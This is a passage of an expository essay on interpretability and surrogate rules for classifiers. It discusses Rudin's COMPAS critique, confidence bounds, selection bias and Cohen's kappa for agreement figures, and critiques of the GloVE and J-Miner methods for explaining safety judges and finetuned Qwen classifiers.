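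Rudin's second objection is that a surrogate may match a black box almost perfectly and still use completely different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. ProPublica, a news organization, fitted a linear model to the scores, found that the fitted model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on it too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate could use race to reproduce the scores of a model that never receives it. Rudin argues that the surrogate couldn't show whether COMPAS uses race, though she doesn't claim to know that it doesn't. She thinks people should call such approximations "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

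On this point she agrees with defenders of the mechanistic view, but she draws a different practical conclusion. They want to look inside the black box, and she wants to replace it. For predicting arrest within two years, she offers a rule list that a learning algorithm found:

- if the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest;
- otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, predict arrest;
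- otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict arrest;
- otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, this list and COMPAS had similar rates of true and false positives and negatives. The two might still disagree about many individuals, but that doesn't matter for her purpose, because the list would replace COMPAS rather than describe it. Her case for replacement is strongest for structured data, such as ages and counts of offenses. It is less clear that a short rule could replace a language model that reads raw text.

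The usual reply to Rudin is that surrogates make errors but can still be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes-or-no matter, because almost every method fails a strict test. An explanation might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or for some kinds of input but not others.

Suppose, for example, that a rule agrees with a classifier on 90% of texts overall. Agreement is 99% on short texts, which make up 80% of the total, and 54% on long ones (0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × 54 = 90). Someone who knows this breakdown can rely on the rule for short texts and ignore it for long ones, instead of having to doubt every prediction equally based on the overall figure.

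Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, make a similar case for medicine. People construct "post-hoc" explanations, including surrogates, for a model that already exists. They note that scientists learn from idealized models that are literally false, and that a doctor who can predict how a system's output would change with the patient's data has some causal understanding of the system. They recommend that doctors also receive information about the system's reliability and known edge cases alongside the explanation. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) likewise calls for refining and systematically validating these methods rather than abandoning them.

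The evidence on whether explanations help users is mixed. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists with access to highlighted X-ray images identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately than the AI system alone. They also cite work in which explanations made teams of people and AI perform worse. Better performance wouldn't show that the explanations were faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn which answers to trust but nothing about how the system reached them.

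The reply to Rudin works for someone who only needs to predict a model's labels, provided the error rate is accurate and future failures resemble the known ones. It doesn't answer her COMPAS example, because a defendant may need to know whether race affected the score, and an error rate only measures how often two sets of labels differ. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) describes an ongoing debate and cites work which found that post-hoc explanations fail to serve their purpose in many legal settings.

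### Where the views part

Some of these disagreements are about what people want from an explanation, and no experiment will resolve them. Others depend on five questions that evidence can help answer.

1. **How reliable are the figures?** The behavioral case rests entirely on measured agreement, and the reply to Rudin assumes a known error rate. Both weaken if the figure comes from a small sample or a favorable choice of rules.
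2. **Do small rules fit real classifiers?** A short rule can match a model on a task built from short rules. Rudin's argument has more force if models trained on real text compute something much more complicated.
3. **Does agreement transfer to other inputs?** If it usually does, a good track record is enough for many purposes. If it often collapses, the mechanistic argument about untested inputs becomes more pressing.
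4. **Does agreement single out one rule?** Several rules may fit the same labels about equally well. This matters little for predicting familiar inputs, but a great deal to anyone who wants to name the features behind a decision.
5. **Does the model use the rule that fits?** A defender of the behavioral view can leave this open. On the mechanistic view, the rule isn't an explanation until someone has tested it inside the model.

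## How far an agreement figure can be trusted

GPT-4's in-distribution score of 100% comes from only 96 answers, 32 for each of three rule functions that Sherburn and colleagues chose using those same answers. Any estimate of how often GPT-4 would match these functions on new problems has to allow for both the small sample and the selection. The plus-or-minus values printed beside the scores don't help much, since they don't account for the selection and probably aren't the standard errors they appear to be. Agreement can also mislead on other datasets, where a rule can match a model on most inputs just by always giving the more common label.

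### Small samples

Let a be the true agreement between a model and a rule function, meaning the share of matches over an unlimited supply of problems of the same kind. If the problems are independent, the chance of n matches in a row is aⁿ. The lower bound on a, at one-sided 95% confidence, is the value that makes this chance exactly 5%:

aⁿ = 0.05, so a = 0.05^(1/n).

If the rule matches the model on all 32 problems, the lower bound on agreement is 91.1%, so the two could still disagree on about one problem in eleven. With one mismatch in 32, the bound falls to 86.0%.

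Solving for n gives the number of consecutive matches needed to support a given level of agreement:

n = ln 0.05 / ln a, rounded up.

A claim of 95% agreement requires 59 problems with no mismatches. A claim of 99% requires 299 with no mismatches, or 473 with one. Thirty-two problems are enough to tell a rule function that fits well from one that fits badly, but not to tell 93% agreement from 99%.

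Papers usually report a percentage with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed share and n is the number of questions. This formula fails when agreement is high. At p = 1 it gives zero, which is why the top-3 table lists GPT-4's score as 100.0 ± 0.0. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) discusses this failure and tests the usual intervals on simulated evaluations. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies treating an average as normally distributed when the sample is large.) Even with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

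They recommend either the Wilson interval, which stays sensible near 100%, or a Bayesian interval that initially treats every true value as equally likely. They consider the exact method, which gave the 91.1% above, a little too cautious. For 32 matches out of 32, the Wilson lower bound is 92.2% and the Bayesian one is 91.3%, so the choice of method matters much less here than the number of problems.

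### Choosing the best three

All of these bounds assume that the rule function was chosen before its score was seen. A top-3 figure doesn't meet this assumption, because its functions are selected by their scores.

Suppose a model's true agreement is 85% for each of the 29 rule functions. On 32 problems, each function averages 27.2 matches, with a standard deviation of 2.0. A given function has a 12% chance of reaching 30 or more, so three or four of the 29 will probably do so by luck. The expected total for the best three is 90.75 matches out of 96, or 94.5%. Reporting only the best three therefore overstates agreement by 9.5 points on average.

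On new problems, the same three functions would average 85%. Even if the new problems were altered in ways that made no difference to the model, the score would fall by 9.5 points, which would look like a failure to generalize. GPT-3's published drop is similar, at 9.17 points.

The real inflation is probably smaller than in this example, because inflation is greatest when many candidates are about equally good. GPT-3's scores on the 29 functions varied widely in a separate test, and a function with a true agreement of 50% has almost no chance of reaching the top three. But the two published figures for each model aren't enough to tell how much of its drop comes from luck in the in-distribution scores that didn't carry over. Suppose GPT-4's true in-distribution agreement were 93.12% on all 29 functions, the same as its out-of-distribution top-3 score. Each function would have a 10.2% chance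 of a perfect 32 out of 32, so about three of them would get one. GPT-4 would then score 100% in-distribution and 93% out-of-distribution even if the alterations had no effect on it. It's unlikely that GPT-4 matches all 29 functions that well, but the top-3 scores alone can't rule it out.

The out-of-distribution score doesn't have this bias, and is a fair estimate of how the chosen functions do on altered inputs, as long as its problems are separate from those used to choose the functions. But the difference between the two scores is misleading.

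A simple correction divides the 5% allowance for error equally among the 29 functions, so that all 29 lower bounds hold at once with at least 95% confidence. For a perfect 32 out of 32, the bound becomes (0.05/29)^(1/32), or 82.0%. The correction is valid however the three functions were chosen, but it is often stricter than necessary. The candidate that scores best in a sample has usually had some luck, so its score overstates its true performance. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, offer a correction that adapts to the amount of selection bias and extends to the top k candidates.

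The same effect appears in rankings of language models. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues examined SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks on which 173 models had scores, in the preprint *SOTA or Luck?* (2026). The two leaders were tied at 79.2%, and correcting for the effect lowers that score by 0.9 points. The top score had risen 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. They also tested the correction by ranking models on half of a benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. Across their benchmarks, the top-ranked model's score was off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it.

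Among candidates of equal ability, the inflation provably shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of problems per function. In the 85% example, increasing n from 32 to 128 would cut the inflation from 9.5 points to about 5.

A better method is to choose the three functions using one set of in-distribution problems, then score the same three on a new set drawn in the same way. The new score has no selection bias, so the gap between it and the out-of-distribution score measures the effect of the alterations, apart from ordinary sampling error. This would be easy with ArticulateRules because a program generates the problems, and a version with 128 problems per rule function already exists for in-context tests. For each function, 32 of those problems could be used to make the choice and the other 96 to compute the new score.

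The preprint *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to searches for a good prompt. When the search ends, the researcher freezes the shortlist of prompts and evaluates it on a separate pool of questions. The researcher splits this pool many times, each time using one part to weight the prompts and the rest to score them. Sherburn and colleagues chose their prompt by comparing several formats on "contains the word W", with 10 problems for each combination of format and number of examples, and keeping the format with the highest average accuracy. Choosing a prompt this way is legitimate, since the prompt is part of the classifier, but a score from the same 10 problems would overstate the chosen prompt's accuracy.

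### What the published error values measure

The top-3 table gives a plus-or-minus value for each score, and the caption of the matching chart labels its error bars as standard errors of the mean. Most of the in-distribution values in the table are too large to be standard errors of the mean. They fit an average of the three rule functions' separate standard errors.

Take Ada, which scored 95.83%, or four mismatches in 96 answers. Suppose its three functions had one, one and two mismatches. With the formula √(p(1 − p)/31), the standard errors are 3.13, 3.13 and 4.35 points. (Dividing by 31 instead of 32 is a common adjustment for small samples.) Their average is 3.53, exactly the published value. The standard error of the average score is smaller, because independent errors partly cancel:

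(1/3) × √(3.13² + 3.13² + 4.35²) = 2.07.

No other way of splitting four mismatches among the functions gives 3.53 by either method. The other models fit the same pattern:

| Model | Mismatches that fit | Average of the three errors | Standard error of the average | Published value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3 (davinci) | 0, 0, 1 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
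| Curie | 2, 2, 2 | 4.35 | 2.51 | 4.35 |
| Babbage | 2, 3, 3 | 4.94 | 2.86 | 4.94 |
| Ada | 1, 1, 2 | 3.53 | 2.07 | 3.53 |

The numbers for GPT-4 and GPT-3 fit both methods, so the evidence comes from the other three. This is an inference from the printed numbers, and only the code behind the table could confirm it.

Elsewhere in the paper, the error values for GPT-3's scores on single rule functions use the same formula with n − 1. For example, 29 matches out of 30 would give the reported 96.7 ± 3.3. The caption lists 20 problems per function, but no number of matches out of 20 gives 96.7%, so the actual number was probably 30. Small slips like this don't affect the paper's conclusions, but they are a reason to check what an error value refers to before using it.

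The choice of error value can change a conclusion drawn from the out-of-distribution scores. Ada beat Curie by 6.04 points. Combining their published error values gives a standard error of 8.4 points for the difference, so the lead looks like noise. But if each model gave 1,440 independent answers, the standard error would be only 1.5 points, about a quarter of the lead.

Neither figure is quite right, because answers that involve the same rule function, or the same kind of alteration, tend to be right or wrong together. The 1,440 answers therefore carry less information than 1,440 independent ones would. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for grouped questions, which add a term for how strongly the answers within a group vary together. But Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered errors are unreliable in small samples, and three rule functions are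 very few groups. If both models had answered the same problems, analyzing the differences problem by problem would give a more reliable comparison.

### Agreement by chance

An agreement of 92%, even if measured exactly, may mean little if one label is much more common than the other. Suppose a model labels 10 inputs in 100 True, as a filter for rare harmful messages might. A rule that always answers False agrees with the model 90% of the time. This 90% is the constant-answer baseline, the agreement a rule gets by always giving the model's more common label. If the model labels a share t of inputs True, the baseline is the larger of t and 1 − t.

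Now suppose that a rule also labels 10 inputs in 100 True, and that it matches the model on 92. The counts must be:

| | Model: True | Model: False | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule: True | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Rule: False | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The rule's agreement with the model is only two points higher than a constant answer's. The rule also misses four of the ten inputs that the model labels True, which are the inputs a user of the filter would care about.

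Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, adjusts agreement for chance. It compares the observed agreement A with the agreement E that two classifiers would reach if they used each label as often as these two do, but independently of each other:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E).

Here the rule and the model would both output True on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of inputs and both output False on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so E is 82%. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and averages 0 for independent labels. It is also 0 for a rule that always gives the same answer, as long as the model uses both labels.

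Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret kappa using a rule that copies the model's label with some probability and otherwise picks True or False at random, in the same proportions as the model. Kappa for such a rule equals the probability of copying. A rule that copies 56% of the model's labels and guesses the rest would therefore get a kappa of 0.56.

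A rule can have a positive kappa and still agree with the model less often than a constant answer does. If the rule above matched the model on 88 inputs instead of 92, its kappa would still be 0.33, but always answering False would match more often. The constant answer is harder to beat here because it agrees with the model 90% of the time, while random guessing in the right proportions agrees 82% of the time.

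Alterations can also produce sets of inputs with only one correct label. In one alteration in ArticulateRules, the whole input becomes an instruction such as "Label this as True", and the correct label under "contains the word W" is False. Sherburn and colleagues tested this on a GPT-3 model that they had finetuned only on ordinary problems. The model scored 0% on 20 of 24 rule functions, about 5% on two, and 100% on the two that begin "does not", as a model would if it nearly always answered True. A model that always answered False would have scored 100% on most of the 24 functions without having learned the rules.

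*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, a preprint, calls a rule faithful only if its kappa with the model is at least 0.8 on held-out data. The rule must also track the model's probabilities, come within three points of its accuracy and pass a test inside the network. Rules for two of the models met all four conditions, on 40 of 49 datasets for one model and 43 for the other. The preprint describes its cut-offs as conventional. A kappa of 0.8 corresponds to 90% agreement if rule and model both assign the two labels equally often, but to 96.4% if both assign False nine times in ten. Kappa can be much lower than raw agreement. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), another preprint, two automatic judges of whether models' written reasoning was faithful agreed on 70.7% of 1,531 cases of one type, with a kappa of only 0.36.

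*Beyond accuracy* (2020) used kappa for a related question, whether two classifiers make mistakes on the same inputs more often than expected from their accuracies. For Craven and Shavlik's decision trees, agreement is 94.1% on the heart data and 85.7% on the promoter data, but the kappas, treating both as two-class tasks, are much further apart, at 0.79 and 0.27. Any two classifiers of that accuracy would reach most of the agreement on the promoter data by chance.

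Kappa can be low even when agreement is high, if nearly all the agreed items have the same label. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, compare cases in which two observers each label 100 items. In one, the observers agree on 85 items and use both labels about equally, and kappa is 0.70. In another, they agree on 90, nearly all with the same label, and kappa is 0.44. In a third, they agree on 90, all with the same label, and kappa is −0.05. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* reports another criticism, that kappa unrealistically assumes people always guess. A rule such as "contains 'lizard'" never guesses, so kappa's chance level is only a point of comparison for it.

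Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer another measure, the B-statistic, which stays closer to the observed agreement when one label dominates. In their third case it is 0.895, even though the two observers never agree on the rare label. The B-statistic therefore seems a poor choice for judging a rule. Kappa is below zero in the same case, so a reader would at least suspect a problem.

It is clearer to report agreement separately for each label. In the example above, the rule matches the model on 6 of the 10 inputs that the model labels True (60%) and on 86 of the 90 that it labels False (95.6%). Balanced agreement is the average of the two, here 77.8%. A constant answer always gets 50%. If a_T and a_F are the agreement on the model's True and False inputs, and t is the share it labels True, then

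agreement = t × a_T + (1 − t) × a_F.

With t = 0.1 this gives the original 92%, and with t = 0.5 it gives the balanced figure. Someone who expects a different mix of labels can use another t, provided the inputs within each label stay similar.

Separate figures also show how little evidence there may be about the rare label. If the model says True on 10% of inputs, a random sample of 32 contains about three of them. Three matches out of three are compatible with a true agreement of only 37%. To support a figure of 95% on True inputs, the rule would have to match the model on 59 of them without a miss, which would take about 590 random inputs. It is more efficient to run the model on many texts and then test the rule on equal numbers of those it labels True and False. Equal numbers also make kappa easier to interpret. Under Klein and colleagues' copying model, kappa equals the probability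 of copying when the language model's labels are evenly split, even if the rule's are not.

Kappa also needs an interval. Klein and colleagues recommend the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the observed pairs of labels, each the same size as the original and with repeats allowed, and recalculates kappa for each one. The middle 95% of these kappa values form the interval. In their simulations, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 inputs.

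### What to report

A report of agreement should give:

- the rule, the model and its prompt, how the inputs were drawn, and how many outputs had no readable label;
- the four counts for True and False from the rule and the model, from which readers can work out the baseline, kappa and the agreement for each label;
- an interval that still works near 100%, with an explanation of any plus-or-minus value and of how the inputs are grouped;
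- the number of rules tried, and the chosen rule's score on new inputs drawn in the same way.

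## Whether small rules fit real classifiers

ArticulateRules comes with a list of candidate rules. Nobody has such a list for a classifier that flags toxic comments or harmful requests, so researchers have to extract a rule from the classifier's behavior or its internal activity.

Two recent preprints fit small rules to real classifiers. GloVE builds its rules from short descriptions of a text, such as "violent language", which other language models write. J-Miner builds them from words that it reads out of the classifier's internal states. Both report high agreement between rule and classifier on some tasks. However, a rule that always gives the same label could reach much of GloVE's agreement, and much of J-Miner's could come from the rule and the classifier both giving the correct label.

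### How GloVE builds a rule

*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, by Jasmina Gajcin and colleagues at IBM, introduces GloVE, a method for explaining judges, which are language models that assess texts. The two judges in the experiments, IBM's Granite Guardian and Meta's Llama Guard, decide whether a text is harmful. Granite Guardian answers "Yes" for unsafe or "No" for safe, with a confidence score for each (*Granite Guardian*, 2024).

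The method first explains individual decisions. Suppose someone asks how to cut the heads off fish they are cooking, and the judge wrongly labels the question harmful.

1. A separate language model lists concepts that would support each label. For "harmful" it might list "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", and for "harmless" it might list "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry".
2. LIME finds the words that count most towards each label, here "cut off" for harmful and "fish" and "cooking" for harmless.
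3. A language model checks each concept against those words and discards any concept that they don't support.
4. The surviving concepts form a local explanation: harmful BECAUSE of cutting off heads and distressing imagery, DESPITE culinary context and genuine inquiry.

GloVE then combines the local explanations from many inputs into a policy for the judge as a whole.

5. It puts all the concepts in a graph, grouped by the label they support. Arrows connect each concept in a BECAUSE clause to the concepts in the DESPITE clause of the same explanation.
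6. It finds a cluster of similar concepts, and a language model proposes several names for the cluster. A tool called FactReasoner estimates how likely each concept is to imply each name. GloVE keeps the name that the most concepts imply, merges those concepts under it, and repeats the process for several rounds.
7. Each remaining concept gives one rule, such as "harmful IF weapon-making request DESPITE video game context".

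A rule with a DESPITE clause applies only if the text contains the main concept and at least one of the conflicting ones. So a request for weapon-making instructions with no video game or other listed excuse wouldn't trigger the rule above, which is a little odd. A concept without arrows gives a simpler rule, "harmful IF" followed by the concept.

These rules are short but not simple to apply. Deciding whether a text contains "distressing imagery" takes a person or another language model, so much of the original task's difficulty remains in that decision.

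The link between the concepts and the judge is also weaker than the preprint suggests. Gajcin and colleagues write that the method verifies that the concepts are enough to flip the judge's decision, but none of the steps above adds or removes a concept to see whether the label changes. The judge's behavior affects the concepts only through LIME's list of words, and a model with no access to the judge's computation supplies the rest. The preprint proves a lower bound on how probable a merged concept is, given the original ones, but the bound shrinks by a constant factor with each round of merging and doesn't imply a minimum agreement with the judge.

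### GloVE's agreement with two judges

Gajcin and colleagues compared GloVE with GELPE, an earlier method that finds locally important words and fits a decision tree to them, on seven datasets of harmful and harmless text. The table gives each method's percentage agreement with each judge. The shares of harmful inputs come from *AgentHarm* (2024) for the first row and from *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) for the others. Gajcin and colleagues may have used different portions of some datasets.

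| Dataset | Harmful inputs | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: GELPE | Llama Guard: GloVE | Llama Guard: GELPE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentHarm | 100 | 88 | 61 | 93 | 97 |
| BeaverTails | 55 | 71 | 71 | 73 | 73 |
| HarmBench (prompts) | 100 | 98 | 34 | 97 | 99 |
| OpenAIMod | 31 | 83 | 71 | 57 | 68 |
| SafeRLHF | 50 | 84 | 56 | 70 | 61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 95 | 22 | 97 | 99 |
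| XSTest | 44 | 74 | 52 | 60 | 63 |

For Granite Guardian, GloVE beats GELPE on six datasets and ties on BeaverTails. For Llama Guard, GELPE is ahead on five datasets and averages slightly higher across all seven, at 80% against 78%.

The highest figures are all on datasets that contain only harmful inputs. A competent judge labels nearly all of these harmful, so the constant-answer baseline is very high. The preprint doesn't report it, but its other figures allow an estimate. Besides agreement A, it gives the F1 score, which here is twice the share of inputs that both rule and judge call harmful, divided by the sum of the shares that each calls harmful. If h_J and h_R are the judge's and the rule's shares, it follows that

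h_J + h_R = (1 − A) / (1 − F1).

On a dataset with only harmful inputs, a classifier's accuracy is the share it calls harmful, so h_J − h_R is the difference in accuracy, which the preprint also reports. GELPE's scores for Granite Guardian on SimpleSafetyTests are A = 0.22 and F1 = 0.35, with an accuracy difference of 0.78. These give h_J + h_R = 1.20, so h_J is (1.20 + 0.78)/2, or 99%. A rule that always answered "harmful" would therefore have matched Granite Guardian about 99% of the time, compared with 95% for GloVE. On AgentHarm, the same calculation gives between 90% and 95%, allowing for rounding, compared with 88% for GloVE.

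For HarmBench, the calculation gives only about 70%, so GloVE's 98% there could be a real success. But HarmBench also has a version made up of model responses, 45% of them harmful, and the calculation fails if the experiment used that version.

GELPE's best scores for Llama Guard also seem to come from rules that always give the same answer. On HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, its rules agree with Llama Guard 99% of the time and are one percentage point more accurate. A rule that always answered "harmful" would get exactly these figures if Llama Guard called 99% of the inputs harmful.

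Always answering "harmless" can also produce high agreement when most inputs are harmless. Gajcin and colleagues tested whether FactReasoner helped by running GloVE without it. On OpenAIMod, agreement with Llama Guard rose from 56% to 73%, but F1 fell to zero, which means that the rules and Llama Guard never both answered "harmful" and every match was on "harmless". Always answering "harmless" would therefore have matched Llama Guard on at least 73% of those inputs, more than GloVE's 57% or GELPE's 68% in the main comparison.

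This leaves four datasets with a reasonable mix of labels. On these, GloVE's rules agree with Granite Guardian on 71% to 84% of inputs, which probably reflects something about how the judge decides, but they still differ from its label on about one input in four or five. The rules agree with Llama Guard on 57% to 73% of inputs, and there is little sign that they do better than always giving the same answer.

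Small differences in the table probably don't mean much, since GloVE's agreement with Granite Guardian on OpenAIMod is 83% in the main comparison but 74% in the FactReasoner test. The preprint's figure of 97% agreement between GloVE's rules and Llama Guard on HarmBench can't be right, because the rules were five points more accurate than Llama Guard, which caps their agreement at 95%. On XSTest, every reported accuracy difference is exactly zero, for both judges and under every alteration, which suggests a scoring error.

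### Robust rules and confused readers

Gajcin and colleagues also altered 100 inputs from each of five datasets and measured how much accuracy the judge and the rules lost. A language model added unrelated text around the input, elaborated on it, or replaced words with synonyms. The model refused to rewrite much of AgentHarm and SimpleSafetyTests, so the researchers left those out. A program removed spaces, inserted punctuation, changed case or swapped words. The rules never lost more than 10 points of accuracy.

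The preprint presents this as a strength, which it would be for a replacement classifier, but a description of the judge should get worse when the judge does. On OpenAIMod, adding unrelated text lowered Granite Guardian's accuracy by 29 points and raised the rules' by four. If the two started about a point apart, as they did in the main comparison, they ended about 32 points apart and could agree on at most 68% of inputs, down from 83%. Inserting punctuation instead raised the judge's accuracy by 19 points and lowered the rules' by two.

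The preprint also tests whether the rules help people predict the judge, as a good rule should on the behavioral view. Eighteen IBM employees saw either GloVE's or GELPE's explanation of a judge and then guessed its labels for 10 prompts from XSTest. Those with GloVE's rules guessed right 60% of the time and those with GELPE's 58%, which isn't a significant difference, but participants rated GloVE's as more useful. The study had no group without an explanation, so it isn't clear that either kind helped. Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that people struggled to understand the rules, and they hope to simplify them.

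### How J-Miner reads variables out of a classifier

In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) look for variables inside the network instead of asking another model for concepts. For their main experiments, they finetuned Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open model with 0.8 billion parameters, separately on each of six yes-or-no tasks: spam in text messages, sentiment in short posts, formality, sentiment in IMDB film reviews, toxicity and sarcasm.

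As a language model processes a text, each of its layers computes a vector for every token. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for each word in its vocabulary, which is how it chooses the next token. J-Miner uses a technique called the Jacobian lens to apply the same conversion earlier in the network:

r = U · Norm( J · h ).

Here h is the vector for one token at a middle layer, and J is a matrix that estimates how changes in h affect the vectors at the last layer, averaged over 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and U is the matrix that turns a final vector into word scores. The result r ranks the vocabulary by how strongly h favors each word.

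J-Miner keeps the three highest-scoring words at each position in the text, in each of the last ten layers. The variable "hate" is on for a text if "hate" is among those words at any position or layer, and off otherwise. J-Miner excludes words that name the task or its labels, such as "toxic", since they might restate the answer.

It then ranks the variables by how differently they behave for the classifier's two labels:

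Δ(v) = | P(v is on, given label True) − P(v is on, given label False) |.

Suppose "click" is on for 60% of the messages the classifier calls spam and 4% of the others. Then Δ is 0.56. Gao and colleagues prove that the highest balanced agreement a rule using only that variable can reach is ½ + ½Δ, which is 78% here. J-Miner ignores variables on for fewer than 3% of texts and keeps the top K of the rest.

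It fits two kinds of rule to the classifier's labels. One is a logical formula that joins up to five variables with "and", "or" and "not". The other is a scorecard, which gives each variable a weight w and adds up the weights of those that are on:

z = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_K c_K.

Each c is 1 if its variable is on and 0 if it is off, and b is a starting score. The rule's output is True if z is above zero. For a post complaining that the first *Twilight* is "soooo bad", the variable "amazing" is on because the network's state at "soooo" indicates it, and this counts toward a positive label. "Bad" and "worse" are also on and outweigh it, so the scorecard gives "negative", as the classifier does. The logical formula also gives "negative", because it requires "bad" and "worse" to be off for a positive label.

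Gao and colleagues also define the minimum variable budget as the fewest variables a rule of a given kind needs to agree with the classifier on at least a chosen share of texts. Computing it is NP-hard, which means no known method is efficient in general. However, a program can rule out budgets of one or two variables by trying every combination, and any rule J-Miner finds that reaches the required agreement sets an upper limit. For scorecards with at least 90% agreement, the minimum is one variable for spam, two for toxicity and three for formality. These minimums hold for the texts used to build the rules. On new texts, the agreement of the best two-variable rule for toxicity fell from 90.5% to 86.3%.

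### Rules over readouts and rules over words

For comparison, Gao and colleagues built scorecards the same way from the words that occur in the text. The table gives the percentage agreement with the classifier on new texts.

| Task | Constant answer | 16 literal words | 1 readout | 16 readouts | Formula, up to 5 readouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spam | 50.0 | 92.3 | 95.0 | 98.3 | 98.0 |
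| Sentiment | 56.2 | 62.3 | 69.8 | 84.3 | 81.8 |
| Formality | 51.5 | 78.7 | 83.3 | 95.3 | 94.0 |
| IMDB | 52.2 | 69.8 | 76.0 | 89.5 | 83.3 |
| Toxicity | 57.2 | 61.0 | 77.8 | 90.5 | 89.5 |
| Sarcasm | 54.8 | 66.3 | 58.3 | 75.0 | 69.3 |
| Mean | 53.7 | 71.7 | 76.7 | 88.8 | 86.0 |

The test sets contain equal numbers of each correct label, so always giving the same answer can't explain the high agreement here, although it can for GloVE. A single readout reproduces 76.7% of the decisions on average, which is more than 16 literal words reproduce. Spam is the only case where a short rule over words works well.

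Agreement was similar for larger Qwen models and for three models from other companies, ranging from 77.3% to 95.3% across four tasks. On the sentiment task, agreement fell as the Qwen models grew, from 84.3% at 0.8 billion parameters to 78.0% at 4 billion. These models are all tiny by 2026 standards, and nobody has shown that rules this short fit a frontier model's classifications of real text.

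It is hard to say whether a small rule fits these classifiers, because the rule's variables are readouts rather than tests for words. The variable "hate", for example, can be on when the word "hate" isn't in the text. On average, a variable's name appears in the text in only 9.8% of the cases where the variable is on. When Gao and colleagues refitted the scorecards without the cases where the name appears, agreement barely changed, from 88.8% to 88.6%. When they kept only those cases, it fell to 63.3%.

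So a person can't work out the label from the scorecard and the text alone, because they also need the variables, and computing those takes most of the 0.8-billion-parameter network. The scorecard is a small rule for the last step of the classification, after the harder step in which the network turns "soooo bad" into "worse". This is compatible with Rudin's claim that simple surrogates of complicated models must fail somewhere, since the complexity is now in computing the variables.

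However, the variables don't simply restate the final label. For sentiment, film reviews and toxicity, readouts from the earliest of the ten layers alone gave 83.0% to 89.0% agreement. In that layer, the label's own score, at the position where the classifier gives its answer, matched the final label only 55% to 60% of the time.

The names may also be less meaningful than they look. Readable names make a rule easier to inspect, but they did not improve agreement. When Gao and colleagues applied the conversion without the matrix J, only 24 of the 64 selected variables had complete English words as names, and the rest had fragments such as "erci" or pieces of other scripts. Mean agreement on four tasks was still slightly higher without J, at 90.8% against 89.9% with it.

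To run the scorecards without the classifier, Gao and colleagues trained a much smaller network, with 33 million parameters, to predict the 16 variables from the text. It got all 16 right on only 18.4% of inputs, but the scorecard agreed with the classifier 91.1% of the time using these predictions, more than it did using the true values. Training the small network further on the classifier's labels raised agreement to 93.3% but made the predicted variables less accurate overall, so agreement can rise even as a rule's inputs move further from what the classifier computed.

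### Deleting words and ignoring positions

If a scorecard describes what the classifier responds to, it should help predict how the classifier's output changes when the text changes. For each text, Gao and colleagues took the variable with the largest effect on the scorecard and deleted the words at the positions where it had appeared. The sign of the variable's weight predicts which way the classifier's score should move. In one toxic comment, the variable "hate" appeared at the words "dark" and "shameless". Deleting those two words moved the classifier's score from +7.00 to −6.13 and changed its label to non-toxic. Deleting "won" and "best" instead did not change the label.

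Most cases were less clear. Averaged over the six tasks, the classifier's score moved in the predicted direction 60.9% of the time, compared with 48.5% after deleting the same number of random words. The difference was clear on every task, ranging from 6.7 points on sarcasm to 21.5 on toxicity. The test covers only the 63% of texts where the deletion was feasible, and a shift in the predicted direction doesn't necessarily change the label. Deleting a word can also switch several variables at once, so the result shows that the words matter to the classifier, but not that any single variable does. Showing that would require intervening on the classifier's internal state.

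In another test, J-Miner ignored every position without a letter or digit, mostly punctuation. The texts, the network's states and the scorecard's weights stayed the same. Agreement fell from 84.3% to 80.5% on sentiment and from 90.5% to 84.7% on toxicity. Since only the positions J-Miner read had changed, these falls show that some of the evidence is in the network's states at punctuation marks. Ignoring only full stops, exclamation marks and question marks accounts for 5.2 of the 5.8 points lost on toxicity.

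### Other kinds of surrogate

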